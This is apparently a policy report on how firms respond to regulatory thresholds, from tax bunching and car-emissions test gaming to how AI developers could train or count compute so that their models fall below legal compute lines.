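If the distribution would have been smooth without the threshold, a bunch there is good evidence that the threshold changed behaviour. Measuring how strongly people respond is much harder. A bunch of 1,000 taxpayers at a kink could have come from a range of incomes $1,000 wide with one person per dollar, or from a range $2,000 wide with one person for every two dollars. People would be twice as responsive in the second case, but the data would look the same because everyone who started in the range now reports the same income.

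According to Bertanha and colleagues, Blomquist and Newey proved in 2017 that researchers cannot determine the strength of a response from a kink alone, because some unseen distribution would produce exactly the observed data for any strength. Many earlier estimates avoided this problem only by assuming that the distribution had a particular shape, such as a straight line.

A notch is better in principle because it leaves an empty range above the threshold, whose width shows how far people were willing to move. But in Pakistan the range was mostly full of people who hadn't responded. Waseem therefore has to assume that the share of such people stays constant a little further up, and admits that this assumption is considerably stronger than the others.

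Critics of the standard method have proposed giving a range instead of a single number. Bertanha and colleagues assume only a limit on how steeply the unseen distribution can rise or fall. For self-employed married Americans at the kinks Saez had studied, the older approach implied that reported income rises by 0.77% when people keep 1% more of each extra dollar. Under the weaker assumption, one can conclude only that it rises by at least 0.48%. In a standard model, replacing the higher figure with the lower one raises the best top tax rate from 37% to 48%.

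Goff's restriction instead rules out sharp bumps in the hidden part of the distribution. It held in most of the 27 published studies Goff tested it on. Where it failed, the deviations were often small and came mainly from studies of choices that weren't about money. Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) studied self-employed Norwegians, who bunch clearly at a kink in their income tax, and found that the range is often narrow even under weak assumptions. The criticism has therefore made the estimates less precise but hasn't overturned the finding that people bunch.

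Compute thresholds present a more basic difficulty because there are so few models to study. Only a few dozen publicly known models had passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, too few to estimate from a fitted curve how many would lie between 9 and 10 × 10^24 if developers ignored the threshold. Evidence that developers avoid it will have to come from individual models and companies.

### Where bunching is strongest

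Control over the declared number seems to matter most. In both the United States and Pakistan, the self-employed bunched far more than employees, whose employers also report to the authorities. Falsifying a number is also easier than changing real output. If Pakistani companies bunched without cheating, their output would have to be implausibly sensitive to tax, with an elasticity of 15 to 133, when Waseem considers even 5 high. The estimates are also consistent with companies overstating their costs by 15% to 67% of taxable profit.

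A threshold changes behavior only if the stakes are large enough to notice. They were too small for Norway's audit threshold and Spain's lower tax rate, and perhaps for most of the American kinks, where only the tax on the next dollar changes.

People also need time to learn where a threshold is. In Pakistan, between 15% and 30% of taxpayers in the dominated regions had miscalculated their own tax, compared with 5% to 10% of those just below the notches. Over time, fewer people landed in the dominated regions, and hardly anyone stayed there for more than three years. Spain's inspection threshold didn't change for 13 years, so firms had plenty of time to learn where it was.

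AI developers can control their position relative to a threshold and know where it is, because they count their own compute, plan training runs months ahead, and can find the figures of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in published laws. The stakes vary between laws. For a company with less than $500 million in revenue, crossing California's compute threshold brings little more than a short report and a duty to disclose incidents, which is closer to the Norwegian audit. The European duties at 10^25 FLOP include evaluations and a regulator that can demand changes. They are more like the Spanish tax unit, and judging by these studies, avoidance would be greatest there.

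## What do firms do under environmental limits and tests?

Tax rules mostly concern sums of money, which a firm can lower only by doing less business or declaring less. Environmental rules concern physical things such as cars, farms and city air, which gives firms more ways to respond. They can redesign a product to fall on the better side of a limit, prepare it for the test, or pollute on days when nobody is measuring. Researchers can also compare the official numbers with fuel receipts or satellite readings, so they can often estimate how inaccurate those numbers are. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez could not do this for Spanish firms' sales.

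### Cars designed around a line

The United States taxes new cars that burn a lot of fuel. The tax is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon and $1,000 for one rated at 22.4, and it rises in steps to $7,700. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) shows that carmakers adjust their ratings to land just on the better side of such steps. The paper also found this behavior around the fuel-economy labels on new cars, which round the rating to a whole number, so 29.5 becomes 30. Canada's 2007 rebates and levies had similar steps.

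Even if the whole improvement is real, going from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon saves only about 30 gallons over 150,000 miles, and the government gives up $1,000 for it.

In Japan, fuel-economy rules gave carmakers a reason to make some cars heavier. Each car's target drops in steps as its weight rises. Under the older of two recent standards, a 1,450 kg car that travelled 12 km on a litre of fuel would have missed its target of 13 km. With another 70 kg, it would have reached the 1,520 kg step, where the target was only 10.5 km, and passed easily. Regulators judge a company on the average of all its sales, so the surplus could also have offset a less efficient model.

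Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, sorted all new car models sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013 into bands of 10 kg. In the years up to 2008, far more models than expected sat exactly at the steps:

| Weight at the step | Target just below the step | Target from the step up | Models at the step, relative to the number expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 kg | 17.9 km per litre | 16.0 | 2.4 times |
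| 1,270 kg | 16.0 | 13.0 | 2.5 times |
| 1,520 kg | 13.0 | 10.5 | 3.8 times |
| 1,770 kg | 10.5 | 8.9 | 3.5 times |
| 2,020 kg | 8.9 | 7.8 | 8.5 times |

In 2009 the government introduced a new set of steps, and the clusters moved to the new weights. Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made about 10% of models heavier, by 110 kg on average. They assumed that no model moved up more than one step, so the true increase may be larger. Heavier cars burn more fuel and do more damage to whoever they hit. Ito and Sallee roughly calculate that the added weight would cause about 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

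Japan also began paying buyers about $1,000 towards any model that met its new target. Ito and Sallee followed 675 models from 2008 to 2012. Most of the ordinary cars that came to qualify had become both more fuel-efficient and heavier, and they usually only just met the target. Very small models, known in Japan as kei cars, sit in a weight range where extra weight hardly eases the target, and most of those that came to qualify had become more fuel-efficient and slightly lighter.

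President Biden's revoked executive order on AI had the same weakness, because its reporting threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A developer could have avoided the lower threshold by adding ordinary text until biological sequences no longer made up most of the data, possibly without making the model any worse at biology.

### Cars tuned to the test

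Before 2007 the EU had no binding limit on carbon dioxide from cars. That year the European Commission proposed that each carmaker's new cars should emit no more than 130 grams per kilometre on average, a cut of 18%. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, calculates that a company still at the 2007 average would have owed about €1,280 per car once the limit applied in full in 2015, compared with an average car price of €22,250. By 2014 every carmaker had reached the target, at least in laboratory tests.

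The official figure came from a test on a kind of treadmill, on which a professional driver drove the car through a fixed series of speeds. Carmakers funded the outside laboratories that ran the test, and the rules did not expressly forbid modifying the car sent in. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) reports that companies removed optional equipment and side mirrors, taped over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. Companies could also tune an engine to the exact accelerations of the test.

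Reynaert and Sallee measured the cars' fuel use on the road with records from a Dutch fuel-card company, which showed the litres bought at each stop and the odometer reading the driver typed in. The final sample covered 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers. Cars released in 1998 used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and those released in 2014 used almost 55% more. Between 2008 and 2014, fuel use on the road fell only from 6.5 to 5.9 litres per 100 km, while the official figure dropped to below 4. Reynaert and Sallee conclude that about 65% of the official gains since the rules were introduced were false.

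The drivers had company cars and mostly did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less gently than other people. That could inflate the gap in every year, but it would not explain why it grew. Changes in the mix of models, the season or the distance driven do not explain the growth either. When Reynaert and Sallee allowed for the age of the cars, the gap still widened by 34 percentage points. They had no carmakers outside the rules to compare with, so the case for gaming rests largely on timing. The gap had been fairly steady for about a decade while the same test supplied the figures on consumer labels, and it grew sharply when fines and taxes came to depend on the result, much as Goodhart's law predicts.

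Reynaert looked at a shorter period, up to 2011, and attributed 70% of the extra technical progress to gaming. In his simulation, the policy cuts real emissions by 5% instead of 18%.

When carmakers game fuel-economy ratings, their cars burn more fuel than the label promises. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers still benefit overall, even when the ratings fool them, because gaming costs less than honest compliance and keeps prices down. The extra emissions harm everyone else. AI customers are in a similar position, since a business may pay less for a model whose developer has skipped a safeguard, and strangers would suffer most of the harm from its misuse. Customer complaints are therefore a weak check on gaming.

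Competition adds to the incentive to game. In the same simulations, a carmaker whose rivals are all honest gains roughly three times as much from gaming when the rule is binding as when it is not. In the Dutch data, all ten of the best-represented brands show a wider gap in later years.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Unlike taping over a door seam, which exploited a loose rule, Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests broke the law. It also involved a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engine software contained what regulators call a defeat device, which used signals such as steering, speed and air pressure to detect when the car was in a laboratory test. The software ran the pollution controls in full during a test and cut them back on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the American limit.

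Repeating the official test would never have exposed Volkswagen's cheating software, because the cars passed every time. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, fitted portable analysers to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The engineers, who had not been looking for cheating, published the results in May 2014. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after American regulators made clear they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

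The regulators' power to withhold approval mattered as much as the measurements, because a company that can go on selling can easily explain away a strange result from a university laboratory.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

Under the US Clean Air Act, counties must keep fine particles in the air below national limits. The government estimated in 1993 that measuring them every day cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day. Many sites therefore measure only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates a year ahead.

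*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compares satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 on monitored and unmonitored days. Near 1,193 sites that were monitored every sixth day, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. It was level across those five days and dipped only on the sixth. The difference was over 7% when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual limit, and almost zero when the air had recently been clean.

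Few other explanations would fit a six-day cycle, since neither the weather nor the working week follows one. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same six-day calendar but measured other pollutants with no legal limit. The gap disappeared in places where a six-day monitor had closed.

Factories are unlikely to have organised this alone, because they seldom see last month's readings and a county may have many factories. Local governments do see the readings, and they lose federal road money if their county fails the air-quality standard for long enough. They can also issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that they were about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one. That amounts to only about 100 extra warnings,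 so they can explain at most part of the pattern.

Sites that measured every third day showed a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. More frequent checks may therefore remove most of this gaming even if they aren't daily, although Zou did find some gaming at three-day sites far from any daily monitor.

AI companies concentrate their tests around a release, and they choose the release date. A developer could test a model, publish the results, and then add tools or further training that make it more capable. The EU requires developers to keep assessing systemic-risk models for as long as they are on the market, which partly addresses this problem if the assessments are frequent enough and the developer cannot predict all of them.

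### Doubtful readings in Chinese cities

American monitors measured pollution accurately on the days they ran, but Chinese cities reported their own pollution and could alter the readings without cleaning the air. Each large city published a daily pollution index, and a day at 100 or below counted as a "blue-sky day". *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* explains that from 2003 a city needed blue-sky days at least 80% of the time to qualify for a national environmental award, and from 2007 it needed 85%. The number of blue-sky days also affected how the government judged local officials.

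Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested daily reports from 2001 to 2010 for a break at the cut-off. They found a suspicious one in the levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) reported by about half of the cities. The doubtful reports tended to fall on days when they were hardest to detect. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, estimated that between 4% and 16.8% of the blue-sky days Beijing reported each year were manipulated.

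This kind of test detects only cities that alter readings close to the threshold. A city that cut every reading by a fifth would leave no break in the data at 100. The later switch to automatic monitors suggests that underreporting was large overall. As stations in 123 cities changed over, reported PM10 rose by an average of 35 micrograms per cubic metre. The mean after the switch was about 100, so the old readings had apparently missed around a third of the pollution.

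Automation then gave cities a reason to seek favor with the firms that operate the monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* documents that cities awarded other contracts to the firms assigned to run their stations, and that pollution dropped around the time of signing. A reform had no effect on these contracts where the official was 58 or older, which suggests that the motive was promotion.

The Illinois AI law forbids a developer from having a financial interest in its auditor. But the developer still hires and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants the work again next year has a reason to be lenient. The Chinese contracts show how a separate company with its own instruments can still come to depend on the body it is supposed to monitor.

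### Farms that stay small

In 2003 the US government tightened its water-pollution rules for large livestock farms, with a threshold of 2,500 animals for pig farms. Sneeringer and Key (2011), in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, studied whether farms adjusted their size to avoid the rules. They used the agricultural censuses of 2002 and 2007 and looked at farms that only fatten pigs for slaughter (The Pig Site, *Strict Rules Limit Farm Size*, 2012). In 2002 the number of farms changed smoothly as size passed 2,500, but by 2007 it changed abruptly at that point. An estimated 8% of the farms near the threshold that would have come under the rules had stayed just below it, and the share reached 23% in some states. These farms gave up the lower cost per animal that comes with a larger herd.

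Most of the avoidance came from new farms that opened at a size just below the threshold. An established farmer with barns for 3,000 pigs loses money by leaving them half empty, but a new farmer can build a smaller barn. AI developers are more like the new farmer because they plan each large training run afresh. They may own far more chips than a run below the threshold needs, but they can use the rest for other work.

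Compliance costs also affected farms that did not stay below the threshold to avoid regulation. *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture* (Sneeringer and Key, 2010) found that farms in states with higher compliance costs grew 23% less than comparable farms elsewhere. Regulated farms in those states were also 5.8% more likely to close.

The rules still reduced water pollution despite avoidance. In *Size-based regulation and water quality*, Chen, Lade and colleagues (2025) linked the records of Iowa hog farms to water monitors downstream and found that the 2003 rules cut ammonia downstream of the large farms by 6 to 8 percentage points. But Lade told Ohio State University that the rules probably need rethinking to be effective and worth their cost to farmers.

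Limiting the size of pig farms does little for a river if the industry spreads its pigs across more farms under the limit, since two farms with 2,400 pigs each can pollute as much as one with 4,800. Actually keeping AI models under a threshold is more reassuring, because two weak models do not usually add up to one strong model.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

These percentages do not transfer to AI developers. Whether carmakers alter 10% of their models or farmers avoid a rule 8% of the time depends on the price of steel, the size of a barn and the details of each rule. The incentives are more general. Carmakers, city governments and farmers all responded when a number determined what they owed or how their superiors judged them, and they mostly chose the least expensive way to change that number.

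Detecting the same behaviour among AI developers will be much harder. Ito and Sallee had data on more than 1,100 car models in every year, whereas only a few dozen AI models were known to have passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. If developers had altered one in ten of those, as carmakers did in Japan, they would have altered about three models. AI companies also do not routinely publish the figures a statistical test would need, while carmakers have to put an official fuel rating on every new car.

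Rapid change also makes gaming harder to detect in AI. The gap between European cars' laboratory and road results was fairly stable before the rules arrived, so its later growth stood out. AI has no such baseline, because training methods keep improving and a new model can match an old one with less compute. If a model performs unusually well for its declared compute, the developer may have left operations out of the count or found a better training method. Developers also replace their models within months, perhaps before an investigator has worked out which explanation is right.

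Volkswagen's critics could measure the exhaust of an ordinary car. The closest equivalent for AI is to repeat a capability test on the released model, which outsiders can do without the developer's help, though not for models that a company uses only internally. Using a model does not show outsiders how many operations went into training it. Publishing the weights helps a little, because anyone can then count the parameters, but outsiders must still take the developer's word for the amount of training data. To check the number of operations, they would need records of chips, electricity or cloud bills, which the developer and its suppliers hold.

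Even complete records of AI training would reveal less about harm to the public than the Dutch fuel cards did. Carbon dioxide and particles cause the damage that the rules aim to prevent, so measuring them on the road or from space shows directly how much protection the public has lost. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model could do if misused, and regulators hope never to observe the worst outcomes.

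## Can a developer stay under a compute line without losing much capability?

Training with less compute normally makes a model less capable, but the loss may be small, or the developer may make up for it by other means.

### What a smaller training run costs

A language model's average error in predicting the next token is called its loss. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law, to more than 400 training runs. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens,

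loss ≈ 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28.

No model can predict text perfectly, and the fitted value of the unavoidable error is 1.69. The other two terms are the reducible loss, which falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15 if the developer splits its compute optimally between parameters and tokens. Training with 20% less compute therefore raises the reducible loss by about 3.4% (0.8^−0.15 ≈ 1.034).

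| Compute used, as a share of the plan | Increase in reducible loss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 43% (the largest cut in the earlier worked example) | 14% |
| 10% | 41% |

Near 10^25 FLOP, the formula gives a total loss of about 1.85, of which 0.16 is reducible. A 3.4% rise in the reducible part raises the total by 0.3%. A developer that had planned to use 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP could stop at the European line, and few customers would notice.

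These figures extrapolate the formula beyond its data, because Hoffmann's largest run used only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula also covers only one fixed recipe for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Loss is also only a rough guide to ability. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that some abilities appear to jump while loss improves gradually, so a small cut in compute could leave performance on most tasks unchanged but considerably reduce it on one.

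### Training an existing model further

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of data after pretraining. Pistillo and Villalobos imagine a developer that has a model below the line and wants a better one. It gives the old model a large amount of general training instead of starting a larger run. If the law doesn't count fine-tuning compute, the improved model stays below the line. President Biden's revoked order left unclear whether that compute counts, while the AI Act refers to cumulative compute.

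Until recently, fine-tuning was usually too small to matter. It often used less than 1% of pretraining compute and mostly adjusted abilities the model already had. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They calculate that 14.4% more compute cuts the loss by 2%, which is enough to detect. But they apply the exponent of −0.15 to the total loss. If it applies only to the reducible part, as in the formula above, a 2% cut near 10^25 FLOP takes about six times the compute, so more of the same training improves the model much less than they suggest.

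Reasoning training saves much more compute. It teaches a model to work through a problem before answering, and the first models trained this way appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that this training cut the pretraining needed for the same performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training matches one with $200 million of pretraining. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at coding and search.

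Even if a regulator counted every operation, the total in that illustration would fall by almost 90%. The tenfold figure rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks. OpenAI also seems to have acted under pressure from competitors rather than to avoid a rule. The saving in compute was partly temporary, because reasoning training had started from almost no compute and Epoch AI expected it to take up a large share of the whole budget within about a year.

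### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1, using models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family as students. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives their scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

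| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH, which suggests that the saving depends heavily on the ability tested. Epoch AI guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. Small distilled models often do worse at recalling facts, and developers may have tuned them to particular benchmarks.

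The dangerous abilities may be among those that transfer well through distillation. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models distilled without permission fall short of the original's full performance and appear comparable only on select benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer consistently true, and gives the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as an example.

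Distillation only works if somebody has trained a teacher model. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, explains in a note that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but does not reach higher ones. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that a developer could train a teacher above the line, keep it in-house and sell only the student. In California the company would still be a frontier developer, because training a model with more than 10^26 operations is enough, whether or not the company sells it.

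Other methods reuse a trained model more directly. In trial-and-error learning, an old agent can guide a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which this cut the compute needed to match the old agent by a factor of 10 to 15, but the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of only 2 to 5. In model expansion, the developer adds untrained parameters to a small trained model and continues training the enlarged one, which learns faster than it would from scratch. Reported savings range from about 20% to 76%. A 76% saving would bring a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP under the European line. However, the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and used models that are tiny by current standards, so the savings may not carry over to today's models.

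### Spending more when the model is used

A developer can also train a smaller model and use more computation on each request, for example by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning or by generating hundreds of answers and picking the best. The operations used to run a trained model are called inference compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request can replace about 99% of the training compute. Beyond that, most abilities level off. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can make up for a thousand- to ten-thousandfold cut in training compute, probably because answers are easier to check.

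The extra cost recurs with every request, so this is an expensive way to serve millions of customers, but the cost does less to deter misuse. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, a thousandfold increase brings it to $10, which a criminal looking for a single working cyberattack would pay.

The estimates come from experiments before 2025. Multiplying them by the savings from reasoning training would count some of the same gain twice, because part of reasoning models' advantage comes from their longer answers.

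### A fixed line loosens on its own

Even if no developer tries to avoid a threshold, better training methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given ability every year. Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. If the rate had been constant since then, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP at the time would now, two and a half years later, take this much:

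| Yearly reduction | Compute for the same ability in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3-fold | 6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 50-fold | 6 × 10^20 FLOP |

The last row is hard to believe, and the third would put the model below even the EU's 10^23 line for general-purpose models. But if the compute needed fell only threefold each year, the developer could still train the same model with a sixteenth of the original compute.

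Estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much because developers rarely disclose their compute, so researchers have to fit trends to a handful of models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, then weights the levels by judgement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) got a factor of 6, 10 or 20 a year depending on the method. The figure of 10 is the median of estimates that ran from 2 to 400, and the paper calls that method quite unreliable. Distillation also inflates apparent progress, since the compute reported for a student model usually leaves out the compute that went into its teacher.

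A developer that stays small may miss part of the measured algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In small experiments, the transformer needed 6 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 gives a factor of more than 20,000. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also reports that most of the gain from 2012 to 2023 depended on scale. Changes that pay off more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700 to the total gain of 6,930 times, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. If most gains come from running a few good ideas at ever larger scale, a developer that keeps training at 10^25 FLOP will improve much more slowly than the headline estimates imply.

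That conclusion rests on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, and the experiments did not test better data or later stages of training. Epoch AI thinks better data matters a great deal, partly because models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that researchers may have found ideas suited to large runs because they were scaling up. If compute stayed limited, they might look for ideas suited to small runs instead. A threshold could lead companies that want to stay below it to do the same.

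Heim and Koessler call such efficiency gains natural progress rather than circumvention. The European Commission (2025) notes in its guidelines that it may adjust the 10^25 line to account for better algorithms, but does not say whether the line should rise or fall. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a threshold must be lowered once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. The AI Act, however, defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. By the Act's relative standard, 10^25 is therefore becoming too low, because it covers more and more models that are far from the frontier.

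### Dividing the work between companies

Splitting a training run into stages does not help a company acting alone stay under the EU's compute line, because the European Commission treats all later training by the same developer, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. When several organisations build a model for a consortium, the coordinator usually counts as the model's developer.

An independent company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes responsible for the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit under the guidelines is a third of the relevant compute threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model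 must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties itself.

Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and an unrelated company trains it further with another 3.2 × 10^24. Training the finished model took 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the first company stayed under the line and the second used less than a third of the original compute, so neither would normally have to meet the systemic-risk duties.

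That gap is small. A more serious weakness is that a modest amount of training can change a model a great deal. In Epoch AI's illustration, reasoning training using a tenth as much compute as pretraining, far below the one-third figure, improved the model as much as making the pretraining run ten times larger. The one-third figure is only an indicative criterion for a significant change in the model, so the Commission has some room to act on smaller modifications.

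California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have used a fixed amount. It would have treated a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, as a new covered model. That compute threshold is 30% of the compute used to train a model at 10^26 operations, but only 3% for one at 10^27. The European rule would normally let a company use 3 × 10^26 FLOP, thirty times the systemic-risk line, to modify the larger model without becoming its developer. The Commission prefers a relative figure because adding the same data to a larger model takes more compute.

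SB 1047 also left a gap below its threshold, because it would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already covered. A covered model was one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. As Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill, a developer could have trained a model to just below that level and then fine-tuned it heavily without the additional operations being counted.

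### Do the best models still need the largest runs?

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute thresholds are hard to circumvent because, with a given design and training method, a developer cannot use less compute without losing capability. By contrast, a developer might lower a benchmark score without changing the model much. They also recommended leaving fine-tuning out of the count, partly because it usually used only about 1% as much compute as pretraining. Reasoning models have undermined that recommendation, but the main argument has held up fairly well for the most capable models.

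The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In April Epoch AI concluded that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models, because the leaders also have strong researchers, can copy in return and can run more experiments. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

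The strongest challengers have also grown very large. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published.

Developers who follow the leaders can still get close to them with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European line. R1 approached OpenAI's o1 within months on some benchmarks. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much compute as R1, though it calls that figure speculative. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found open-weight models only four months behind the best closed ones on average. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate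 the gap by almost a factor of two.

A company that wants to lead cannot stay below 10^25 FLOP, because it would have less than a tenth of the compute of the largest runs. A company content to follow can stay below that line and wait for training to become more efficient. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, an ability that first takes 10^26 FLOP will take 10^25 a year later. At threefold a year, the wait is about two years. Under a fixed compute line, the first developer to reach a dangerous ability may have to test for it, but later developers may reach the same ability without crossing the line.

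## What counts as training compute, and how far can the total be moved?

A developer can also lower its declared total without changing its model. The developer estimates training compute, since no meter records it, and has to decide which of its computations count as training.

### Two ways to estimate the total

The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

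Peak speed is the maximum on the manufacturer's data sheet, about 10^15 operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip when it works with 16-bit numbers. Chips fall well short of that because they spend time waiting for data, so the developer multiplies peak speed by the share of it the chips achieved, called utilisation. Suppose a company runs 4,000 H100s for 70 days. At 40% utilisation they perform 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold of 10^25, while at 45% they perform 1.09 × 10^25 and exceed it.

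Utilisation for language models usually lies between 20% and 60%, according to *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission. A developer can measure its own utilisation, but an outsider who knows only the number of chips and the training dates could misestimate the compute by a factor of three.

For dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the architecture method calculates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Two of the six operations are for the forward pass, which runs a token through the model. The token count includes repeats. One model in the annex to the European Commission's guidelines has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so counting the data only once would make the total 164 times too low.

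The short formula omits the work of relating each token to the others in the text, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a fuller calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The gap would be wider for a model trained mostly on very long documents. The Commission's check on when the short formula is safe compares the number of parameters with a twelfth of the text length. This is far too weak, because any model with a billion parameters passes. The 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, which the guidelines cite, compares a twelfth of the text length with the model's width, which is typically a few thousand.

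Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They proposed that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the mean would be just over the 10^25 threshold. The Commission instead lets developers choose any method, so a company that considers the lower estimate more accurate can report that one.

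### Number formats, recomputation and error

Developers increasingly train with 8-bit numbers, because a chip can do about twice as many operations per second with them as with 16-bit numbers. A company might want to count each 8-bit operation as half an operation. The European Commission and the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, rule this out by counting every operation equally.

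The hardware method still leaves room for accidental or deliberate errors. A chip doing 4 × 10^14 operations per second is running at 40% of its 16-bit peak or 20% of its 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 20% by the 16-bit peak undercounts the compute by half.

Unusual number formats could also lower the declared total. The AI Act's threshold is in floating-point operations, whereas California's covers "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer that managed to train largely in integers could argue that most of its work falls outside the European count. BitNet, an experimental design, stores each weight in a single bit and replaces multiplications with additions, which use less energy. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could then fall to as little as 0.16. But they derive that number from a 38-fold saving in energy, and an addition is still an operation however little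 energy it uses. Adopting their coefficient would cut a developer's declared total by 97%.

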